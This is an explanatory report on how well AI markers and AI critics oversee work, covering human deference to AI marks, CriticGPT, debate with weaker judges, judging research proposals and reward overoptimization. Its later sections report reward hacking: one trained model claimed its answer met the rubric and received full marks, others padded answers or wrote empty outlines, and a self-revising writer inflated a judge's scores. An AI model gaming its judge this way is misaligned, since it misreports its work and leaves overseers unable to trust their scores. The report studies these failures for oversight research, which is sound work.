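A company might report that teachers who reviewed its AI's marks agreed with nearly all of them. This would be good evidence if the teachers had marked independently. If they saw the AI's mark first, some of the agreement comes from the AI's influence on them. Suppose a teacher gives the AI's mark a weight of w, between 0 and 1, and their own judgement the rest:

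final mark − AI mark = (1 − w) × (independent mark − AI mark)

Anchoring shrinks the visible disagreement by the same proportion whether the AI is right or wrong. In the six-essay example used earlier to explain QWK, the teacher, marking alone, gave 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the model gave 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, for a QWK of 0.67. If the teacher had seen the model's marks first and settled halfway between the two sets of marks, the final marks would be 1.5, 2.5, 3, 4, 4.5 and 5. Each squared gap between teacher and model would fall to a quarter, and QWK would rise to 0.86 even though the model was no better. If the teacher's first judgements were right, the students' marks would be less accurate.

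The Greek results show the same thing with real teachers. Those who reviewed a harsh "AI" mark of 5 gave about 6.4 on average, assuming few of them went above the fair mark of 8. Judging the AI by their corrections would put its error at 1.4 points, when it was actually 3. For the same reason, the 88.7% of AI judgements that assistants left unchanged in the FeedbackWriter trial by Lu and colleagues may include mistakes.

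### Marking first

An obvious remedy is to have the teacher decide before seeing the AI's answer, as one of the teaching assistants in Leuven requested. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested this on 240 trainee teachers at a Chinese university, using classroom decisions instead of marks. In one scenario, a student rarely speaks in class but takes notes and finishes the work. The misleading advice was to call on students at random, on the grounds that the student's silence showed a lack of engagement. Participants chose a plan and a reason for it, and their answer counted as correct only if both matched the choice of an expert panel.

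| | Decided first | Saw AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Correct after misleading advice | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Copied the misleading advice in full | 25.8% | 46.8% |
| Correct after good advice | 65.2% | 66.2% |

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice helped a good deal when the advice was wrong. Participants who saw misleading advice first did worse than a third group that had no AI, while those who decided first did about as well as that group. But a quarter of their answers still matched the bad advice. Some of those participants may have made the same mistake without the advice, but in about 10% of cases, people who had started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

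Agreement with the advice is also better evidence that the advice is good when people decide before seeing it. Half of the advice in the experiment was wrong. When a person's decision fully matched the advice, the advice was good 59% of the time if they had seen it first and 72% of the time if they had decided first.

Real AI markers are probably wrong less often than half the time, so the small loss on good advice matters too. If p is the share of advice that is wrong and c is the loss on good advice, in percentage points, the overall gain is:

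gain = 16.2p − c(1 − p)

With the observed loss of 1 point, deciding first is better overall when more than about 6% of the advice is wrong. But the loss is uncertain. At the unfavourable end of the published interval, it would be about 12 points, and deciding first would be better only if more than 40% of the advice were wrong.

A smaller experiment found no overall benefit from predicting first. In *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) had 59 trainee teachers predict students' final grades from records such as absences and earlier marks. Those who predicted before seeing the AI's prediction were about as accurate as those who saw it first, but less confident. This does not necessarily conflict with Yan's result, because the researchers did not plant wrong predictions, and an average over mostly reasonable ones could miss a benefit on the bad ones.

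The larger obstacle is time, because a teacher who marks every essay before looking at the AI's mark still does all the marking. People may do this anyway. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI's grading began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing the results. Some then looked for shortcuts, such as checking only tests with zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to do worst.

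That shortcut would work badly for essays, because score compression puts the AI's largest errors among the middling marks. If the AI gives an excellent essay 4 out of 6, a checker can't tell it from the other 4s by its mark. A random sample would include some of these essays, and a teacher who marked the sample without seeing the AI's marks would get a fair estimate of how often the AI is wrong, but errors outside the sample would remain uncorrected.

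Using a second model as the checker doesn't avoid anchoring either, unless the first mark is hidden from it. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that showing AI judges a random low score, presented as a genuine earlier evaluation, compromises their independence. The prompts with a score also included an attempt number, so the score may not be the only cause.

Other remedies have even less evidence. The Leuven prototype makes the teacher accept or edit each mark separately, but Keulemans and colleagues have not yet tested whether this catches more errors. At the University of Zurich, AI highlighted passages and put exam answers in order before people graded them. This can help graders without suggesting a mark, though highlights can also steer their attention. The university judged the pilot by interviewing the graders, who couldn't report errors they had missed. Megalokonomou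 is developing a training programme on overseeing AI. One way to test it, based on the Greek experiment, would be to mix some deliberately wrong marks with correct ones and count how many of each the trained teachers change.

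## What have experiments with AI critics of AI output found?

AI critics help people, and sometimes weaker models, find mistakes in code and other work that someone can check, but they also report mistakes that don't exist. They are less reliable on research proposals, where deciding whether something is a fault takes judgement. In one 2026 test, the best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of pairs of proposals, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model trained on an AI judge's verdicts can also learn to get good verdicts without doing the work.

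### Finding faults in summaries and code

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues tested their own proposal by training language models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries. People who saw the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who worked alone. The critiques helped even with summaries that people had written to mislead readers. Larger models produced summaries that were harder to criticise, but on most tasks they were still better than smaller models at criticising their own output. The researchers also found signs that the critiques left out some of the models' knowledge about flaws.

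Code is harder to review than a short summary. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, describe how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, the critic that spotted the "/safedir" flaw. To reward a critic for finding faults, someone has to know what the faults are, so the researchers paid contractors to plant them:

1. A contractor adds a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT wrote, and describes it as if reporting it in a code review.
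2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. If it doesn't, the contractor tries a trickier bug.
3. The contractor rates four critiques of the damaged code, three by models and one based on the contractor's own description. The ratings cover whether each critique found the planted bug, missed anything serious, or raised false or trivial problems, as well as its overall quality.
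4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and reinforcement learning trains the critic to raise the predicted rating.

Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less about which critique was better when they hadn't been told what the bug was.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with planted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. The human critics had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per critique, and the raters didn't know who had written each one. The 63% figure is probably a better guide to everyday use, although a person had already caught these bugs once, which makes them easier than average for people to find.

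#### More bugs found, more false alarms

CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. McAleese and colleagues compared contractors working alone, contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique and could edit it, and CriticGPT on its own.

| Who reviewed the code | Serious bugs found | False or trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| Contractor with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |
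| CriticGPT alone | Many more than a contractor alone | Most |

A longer list of complaints is more likely to include the real bug, and also more likely to include a false one. CriticGPT has a setting that controls this. It searches through 28 samples for the critique with the highest score:

score = predicted rating + λ × number of passages criticised

Raising λ produces longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but raise more false alarms. Adding a person improved on this tradeoff, giving fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone would have given at the same level of thoroughness. The contractors often deleted CriticGPT's comments but seldom added their own, so they helped mainly by removing invented bugs and did little about bugs that CriticGPT missed. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance between missed bugs and false alarms is best for training, because finding out would require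 collecting ratings and training a model again at each setting.

They also ran the critic on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the problem substantially lowered the rating. In the other 76%, it was false or too small to matter much. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. Part of the gap between 24% and 6% comes from the critic choosing which answers to send for review, and part may come from reviewers deferring to the critic, as teachers did to harsh AI marks.

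The code in these tests was short, and the planted bugs differed from the mistakes that models make naturally. McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether a model trained with the critic's help writes better code, which is the purpose of the method.

### When the judge is weaker than the model

The contractors could run the code and look things up. As models improve, overseers may be less capable than the models they oversee. Researchers simulate this by having a small model judge a larger one on problems whose answers only the researchers know.

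*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. A strong model wrote a solution and argued for it. The same model, acting as critic, then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave its reasons. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic, so the judge saw only the arguments in favour.

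Simple accuracy would flatter a judge that approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, such a judge is right 70% of the time and catches no errors. Elasky and colleagues therefore used a measure called macro-F1. For each verdict, "correct" and "incorrect", they combined precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The judge that approves everything gets 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

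| Task | Strong model | Judge | Gain from adding a critic (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (n.s.) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (n.s.) |

In the three pairings that benefited, the judge approved a share of wrong solutions that was 7 to 10 percentage points lower with the critic than without it, and didn't reject many more correct ones. For a program, the critic might supply an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can then work through. A second strong model arguing for its own solution didn't have the same effect on the programming problems.

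Elasky and colleagues think a pairing benefits only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the pairings that benefited, judges who reached the right verdict with a critic had worked through the problem themselves in at least 91% of the reviewed transcripts. For the gpt-oss judge, that figure fell from 82% under consultancy to 31% with a critic, because the judge mostly summarised who had said what. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show whether the failure of just one would be enough to prevent the benefit.

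In the pairings where the critic helped, rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. When Elasky and colleagues removed them and kept only the opening statements, 94% to 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. A single critique can therefore replace a full debate while using less computation, at least when the aim is to label an answer right or wrong.

In those pairings, the judges' macro-F1 was also within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly, without a judge. The reason to keep a judge is that the critic might be dishonest, but this experiment didn't test dishonest critics, since it let each critic take whichever side it believed.

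#### Critics weaker than the model they criticise

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin and colleagues used a critic with less knowledge than the model it criticised. The stronger model's answers still improved after revision on all three tests.

| Test | First answer correct | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Following detailed instructions | 61.6% | 72.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 50.5% | 52.0% |
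| Competition mathematics | 71.7% | 75.0% |

The gain on instructions is substantial, but the experiment never had the strong model revise its answer without a critique, so some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. The mathematics test had only 60 problems, so the improvement there amounts to two more problems solved.

Bad critiques could also do harm. Jin and colleagues gave the strong model four attempts at each science question and counted the question as solved if any attempt was right. The model solved 74.8% of the questions without critiques and 77.3% with the usual ones. It solved 68.2% when the researchers picked, where they could find them, critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one.

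They then trained the strong model to give, without a critique, the answer it would have given after reading one. To avoid learning from misleading critiques, they kept a critique only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct. Average accuracy on instructions rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On science questions it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. The filter needs the correct answers, so this method doesn't yet solve the problem of supervising work for which nobody has them.

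#### Models that make the same mistakes

In all five of Elasky and colleagues' pairings, one model played both proposer and critic, and the judge came from the same family. A critic can't point out a mistake that it would make itself. When these critics were wrong, they mostly approved bad solutions and seldom invented faults in good ones.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models' mistakes overlap. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce:

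similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 68% of the questions (0.8² + 0.2²). If they agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities each model assigns to the possible answers.

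Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for those models' accuracy. They also found that a strong model gained more from training on a weaker model's answers when the two were less alike, presumably because the answers then contained information the stronger model lacked. The more capable the models were, the more similar their errors tended to be. A second opinion is worth less when it comes from a similar model, as with AI essay markers that share errors. Taking the critic from a different model family is an obvious precaution, but it will help less over time if the best models are becoming more alike.

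### Judging research proposals

Some developers want AI to do safety research, including deciding which experiments are worth running. Running a proposed experiment can take weeks, so a critic that recognises bad proposals beforehand would save a lot of time. But recognising a bad proposal is harder than finding a bug, because no test suite exists for a proposal.

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in research proposals to make critics' work easier to score, much as OpenAI's contractors had planted bugs. They took experiments from papers that major machine-learning conferences had singled out, and had a language model write each one up as a proposal. The model then made a second copy with one damaging change, such as giving one method more tuning than the method it was compared with. A typical proposal had about 1,050 words, and the change affected about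 2% of the text. They removed the easiest pairs, which several models had solved, leaving 1,858.

A model had to pick the sounder proposal in each pair. It saw every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%. Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Fable 5 declined to answer 7.8% of the pairs and scored 79.6% on the rest.

Some of the apparent mistakes come from errors in the test itself. People with graduate training in machine learning reviewed a sample of the pairs, and Ebadian and colleagues estimate from this review that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The figure was 66% among the pairs that all three of the strongest earlier models had missed. The true error rate of the best models is therefore probably somewhat lower than the measured rate.

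In the remaining errors, the models had often identified the flaw and then excused it. One model acknowledged that a design leaked information it shouldn't, but preferred it because the proposal disclosed the leak. Another praised a flawed design for following common practice in its field. A third objected to a design that left certain failures out of the results, then approved of the same omission when the proposals appeared in the opposite order. Specific detail and standard methods are usually signs of good research, but the models rewarded them even when they were the flaw.

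Models scored considerably higher on the harder pairs when told that one of the two designs contained a flaw, and higher still when told the type of flaw. An overseer rarely knows either of these things, but Ebadian and colleagues also got better results by giving the models separate reviews of each design with the problems sorted by severity. This method doesn't require the overseer to know that anything is wrong.

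#### When the only answer key is opinion

Even planted flaws simplify the problem, because most weak proposals can't be fixed with one edit. They are unimportant, unlikely to work, or already done. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, used conference reviewers' soundness scores as the standard for 1,099 machine-learning proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton, in *TASTE* (August 2026), moved further into matters of opinion and asked which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains in its summary of the work that human judgement is the only available standard for the tasks that are hardest to verify.

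That standard was itself not very reliable. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers reading each one. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers outside that rater's discussion pair agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had the raters discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Overall agreement changed little, to 49%, but among judgements in which the rater reported strong confidence, it rose from 59% to 68%.

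The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, chosen so that a confident rater had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with that rater on an estimated 77% of the pairs. Fable 5, the best of 19 models, agreed on 60%.

A model that guesses on 92 pairs will score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20. With 19 models tested, one could easily reach 60% by luck. There is some reason to think Fable 5 was not just lucky, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on each pair, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. The other 18 models all scored within the range expected from guessing.

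An imperfect answer key also limits the score that a model can reach. If every researcher picks the better proposal with probability a, and their mistakes are independent, two of them agree with probability:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.77, which gives a ≈ 0.87

If one proposal in each pair really is better, a perfect judge would therefore score about 87% on this test, and a judge that scored 60% would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. Baig and colleagues recorded the raters' discussions and found that 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal, 23% from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views of what makes a proposal valuable. More careful reading would remove the misreadings, but not the differences in what people value.

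Some of the models' errors had a simpler cause. Each proposal answered a question, and the models focused on how well it did so, even though the instructions told raters not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 percentage points, but that is only about three of the 18 pairs.

A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the test was unfair to both the raters and the models, since the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models used little text to reason and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute figure is correct, and such short reviews make the raters' opinions a weaker standard. But the time limit doesn't explain why other researchers, who also had ten minutes, matched those opinions much more often than the models did.

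#### Checkable faults and matters of judgement

The two tests of research proposals allow a rough comparison, because both also report scores for which guessing gives 50%.

| What the model saw | Planted flaw (*Tampered ML*) | Researchers' preference (*TASTE*) |
|---|---|---|
| Two proposals side by side | 86% to 88% (best models) | 60% (Fable 5) |
| One proposal at a time | 69% (Opus 5) | 58% (Fable 5) |

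When shown two proposals side by side, the best models are good at recognising a planted flaw but poor at predicting preferences. In the planted-flaw test, however, the model can compare the two versions to find where to look. When it scored each version separately, much of its advantage disappeared. Separate scoring is closer to the real task, because overseers nearly always have a single proposal and no intact copy to compare it with.

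The evidence for critics is strongest where a critique points to something the overseer can confirm, such as an input that makes a program crash. A person can then discard the false alarms, and a weaker judge can reach a better verdict than it would unaided. A critique such as "this experiment probably won't generalise" gives the overseer much less to check. None of these experiments shows that people judge research proposals better with a critic's help, and *Tampered ML* and *TASTE* tested only models.

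Even when work can be checked, a critic can reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia and colleagues included arguments about computer programs that correctly called a solution right or wrong but misidentified the error. A test that scores only verdicts would count these arguments as correct, and a developer who relied on them would fix the wrong line.

### When the verdict becomes the reward

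In most of these experiments, the judge's verdict had no effect on the model that produced the work. In training, the verdict becomes a reward that the model learns to increase, so the model will tend to learn to produce work that exploits any weakness in the judge.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, because asking people to judge enough answers would have been too expensive. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its scores, which they called the "gold" reward. They then used one of the smaller models as a proxy and optimized a language model to score well on it. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

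The simplest way to apply such pressure is to generate n answers and keep the one that the proxy likes best. For this method, the gold reward followed a curve of the form:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the model's ordinary ones, α is how fast the gold reward improves at first, and β is how quickly the proxy's errors catch up. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

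| Answers to choose from (n) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| About 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

The answer with the highest proxy score out of 22,000 is no better than the highest-scoring of six, although the proxy rates it much higher. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, following the curve d(α − β ln d). Larger proxies, and proxies trained on more data, allowed more improvement before the decline. Because the gold reward was also a model, these curves don't show exactly where the peak would be if real people judged the answers. A developer who sees only the proxy score can't tell when the peak has passed.

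#### Earning credit by claiming to deserve it

For tasks without a single right answer, developers now often give an AI judge a rubric and use its verdicts as the reward. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *OPD Before RL*, trained models this way on health and science questions. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is:

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all positive weights)

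Suppose a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature has three criteria, worth 10, 9 and 4 points. An answer that meets only the first two gets 19/23, or 0.83. Criteria that describe harmful content have negative weights, so an answer that meets one gets a lower reward.

One science question asked for the derivation of a physical formula. After 600 steps of training, one model wrote that its answer presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and added, "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge gave it full marks. Another model's answer, which actually contained formulas, scored 0.648.

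This had become the first model's usual approach. A search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers. Wang and colleagues had the same judge mark the flagged answers again, but told it not to credit mere claims of correctness, and the model's average reward fell from 0.830 to 0.404. About half of the apparent quality therefore came from the judge accepting those claims.

The second model was prepared differently, though both learned from a larger teacher model that could see the rubric. The first model learned to imitate complete answers from a teacher told to maximise the rubric score. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these answers mixed claims of compliance with real content, and that later training reinforced the claims because the judge rewarded them. The second model wrote its own answers and learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The search flagged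 only 1.7% of its answers, and its average score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889 on regrading.

Better instructions help the judge catch this particular trick. For their final comparisons, Wang and colleagues used a different judge that had to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and they checked that the quotation appeared in the answer. An empty claim fails this check, but a confident, mistaken derivation might pass because it contains plenty to quote.

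The problem also persisted in a separate run without the teacher's instruction to maximise the score. The model learned to write outlines that named the parts of a good answer without supplying them, and the judge gave it credit for these outlines too.

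## Which essay results carry over to AI oversight?

The essay results on shared errors, gaming and deference carry over best, because experiments on AI critics have found the same problems. The result on learning carries over only as a warning about measurement. Research on AI training already provides better evidence about convergence than essays do. The strongest argument against the comparison is that training puts far more pressure on a critic than students put on a scorer. But that difference makes AI oversight harder, so the evidence that students can game scorers is still relevant.

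Each inference from essays to critics needs a premise that could be false.

| Essay result | Inference about AI critics | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback improves revisions more reliably than later unaided work | A critic can improve a model's revised answers without improving the model | Models can follow advice without retaining it |
| Agreement with teachers varies with the model, prompt and institution | A critic that works on one task may fail on another | The variation comes from the models, and not only from inconsistent teachers |
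| AI markers make the same mistakes | Several critics can miss the same fault | The shared mistakes aren't peculiar to essays |
| Writers can raise a mark without improving the work | A model trained against a critic will learn to satisfy it by other means | The critic has flaws that the model can find |
| Essays become more alike when a model rewrites them | Training against one critic makes a model's outputs more alike | Critics prefer typical work |
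| Teachers leave much of a wrong mark uncorrected | Overseers will accept wrong critiques | A critique influences people as a suggested mark does |

### Learning gains

In the Michigan trial by Lu and colleagues, AI suggestions improved students' revisions but not their quiz scores. A model can also revise well with a critic's help without getting better at working alone, so a developer has to test it without the critic.

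But the Michigan result is a poor guide to what models can learn. When Jin and colleagues trained a strong model on answers it had revised after a weaker model's critiques, its answers without critiques also improved. The students had one round of comments before each quiz, while the model trained on many examples that the researchers had checked against correct answers. The most useful critiques helped even when they didn't match the strong model's current first answer. They probably contained advice about the task as well as about one draft, which would make them easier to learn from.

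### Disagreement

Some of the variation in essay marking could come from disagreement between teachers. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoids this problem by testing 12 models on computer code that describes a chip's circuits. The test had 114 pairs of modules, and a simulator confirmed which module in each pair was correct and which was buggy. The models saw one module at a time and couldn't run it.

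Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86% when the prompt required it to trace the logic and give its reasons before its verdict. Reliability therefore depends on the model and the prompt even when no teacher is involved.

Some of the false alarms resemble the harshness of AI essay markers. Models reviewing code rejected correct programs for breaking conventions that the specification never mentioned. Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that models marked longer essays with minor grammar or spelling errors lower than people did. These models' marks also tended to match their comments, so a misjudgement in the mark will probably appear in the critique.

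Score compression carries over less well. In *EuroExec* (2026), an AI judge scored language models' work on executive decisions. It overrated the best models and underrated the worst, which is the opposite of what essay markers do. Stretching this judge's scores to correct for compression would make them less accurate.

### Shared errors

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, gave the same AI judges essays by language learners and other kinds of text. On the essays, four judges agreed with one another at an average quadratic weighted kappa of 0.38, but with the human marks at only 0.18. On replies by AI assistants, the figures were 0.66 and 0.31. The judges agreed more with one another than with the human marks on all seven sets of work marked on a graded scale, so the pattern isn't limited to essays.

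Noisy human marks or harshness shared by the judges could produce some of this, but another result from the same study is harder to explain that way. One judge, Jev, returns only probabilities, with no written reasoning. When Jev was most confidently wrong, 96% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent.

Two critics can share errors for two reasons. Each may be wrong so often that they overlap by chance, or the same things may mislead both. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two with a formula for the share of false claims that both critics accept:

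both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each critic accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each accepts 20% and the correlation is 0.36, the share that both accept is 0.04 + 0.36 × 0.16, or 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Halving the share each critic accepts, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces it to 4.2%.

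Their measurements fit this arithmetic. They tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using simple classifiers applied to each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. Choosing a critic from a different developer is therefore a weak precaution compared with choosing a more accurate one.

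### Gaming

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is the closest link between the two settings because it tested gaming with essays and an AI writer. One copy of GPT-3.5, the judge, marked and commented on 23 college application essays, and another copy revised them, for five rounds. The judge's marks rose well above those of human annotators who used the same rubric. The annotators marked the last round's drafts lower than earlier ones. Human marks kept rising with the judge's only for grammar and punctuation.

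Nobody told the writer to exploit the judge, and no training took place. The five rounds of revision are about as many as a diligent student might do. The gap between the judge's marks and the human marks seems to have come from the conversation the writer and judge shared, because a fresh copy of the judge that saw only the current draft gave marks close to the human ones. With GPT-4 in both roles, the judge was still too generous, but human marks rose in the later rounds.

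Training produces larger effects. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on medical and science questions, using an AI judge to score its answers against a rubric. Three stronger models checked the judge's work. With a weak judge, the share of newly earned rubric credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

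The stronger judge did not solve the problem, because the rubric was incomplete. About 90% of its weight rewarded answers for including things such as facts or disclaimers, and only 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts, but the same kind of judges preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without the rubric. The trained model's answers had become more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. Students who pad essays for a scorer that rewards length also raise their scores while making their essays worse.

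Memorised essay templates also have a parallel in AI oversight. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own prompt using an AI judge's verdicts. One revision adopted wording the judge tended to pass, which raised the pass rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

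### Convergence

Most essay studies of convergence measured what happens when a model supplies some of a student's text. They have little bearing on a model in training, because it always writes its own text. Whether critics prefer typical work matters more. *The One-Word Census* (2026) cites research in which AI judges and reward models preferred it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a model's outputs less varied.

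This loss of variety isn't inevitable. In one study from the same review, preference-trained models kept more variety among their high-quality outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models' outputs are more varied than the data they should imitate. These studies concern training on preferences or examples, and training on written critiques could have different effects.

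A critic that reads one answer at a time may also miss the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) points out that every output can score well on its own while the whole set becomes uniform. A teacher grading thirty essays is more likely to notice this.

### Deference

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes showing human raters critiques written by models, but warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive explanation. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this risk in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), using a fact-checking task. Online workers judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate, with different kinds of help from an AI checker. The table covers the 280 sentences on which the checker was least confident.

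| Help from the AI checker | Raters' accuracy when the checker was right | Raters' accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

A critique that includes a verdict can therefore mislead people much as a suggested mark does. In the Greek experiment on teachers, most of the error remained whether the wrong mark was attributed to "AI" or a "colleague", so hiding the source of a critique probably wouldn't help much. Removing the verdict and leaving the evidence helped Jain's raters, but the benefit disappeared once they had more practice. Help that included verdicts and confidence scores then made them less accurate overall.

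### Why pressure matters

A student revises an essay a few times, while training can run through millions of attempts. A simple model shows what difference this makes. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Combining bias and noise gives:

score = quality + error

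Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score, their sum, has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of five draws from a normal distribution averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of five drafts has an expected score of 1.16 × 1.41 = 1.64. Because quality and error have the same variance, half of that expected score (0.82) comes from quality and half from error.

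With 1,000 drafts, the winner's expected score is 4.58 and its expected quality is 2.29. Quality still rises, but the score now overstates it by 2.29 instead of 0.82.

The results change if the critic occasionally makes very large mistakes. In the last column below, the critic badly misjudges something in 1% of drafts, in either direction, and its errors on those drafts have a standard deviation of 100.

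| Drafts to choose from | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality with rare large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 3.18 | 1.59 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.03 |

A set of five drafts seldom includes one that the critic misjudges. A set of a thousand includes about ten, and the highest-scoring draft is nearly always the one the critic overrates most. That draft would score around 150 but be barely better than one picked at random.

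*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if errors in a score are independent of quality, and extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme quality, then demanding ever higher scores leaves expected quality where it started. If extreme errors are rare enough, expected quality keeps rising. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models and found that the scores looked roughly normal, which suggests the second, safer case. But sampling is a poor way to find very rare errors, and they doubt that real errors are independent of quality.

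No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports that in early trials a language model often agreed with the average teacher but sometimes made choices that the organisation's staff found baffling.

How common the overrated work is also matters. Wahi gives an example with five possible outputs, where average quality starts at 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. From the published values, one can work out two cases:

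- The critic overrates an output that the model produces half the time. Choosing the best of five cuts quality to about 0.03.
- The critic overrates outputs that the model produces only 4% of the time. Choosing the best of five raises quality to 0.65, and choosing the best of 1,000 cuts it to 0.10.

Essay results are therefore stronger evidence of a critic's weaknesses than of its reliability. If students can find a flaw in a few attempts, a model trained against a critic with the same flaw will very likely find it too. But a scorer that no student has beaten could still fail badly when used to train a model.

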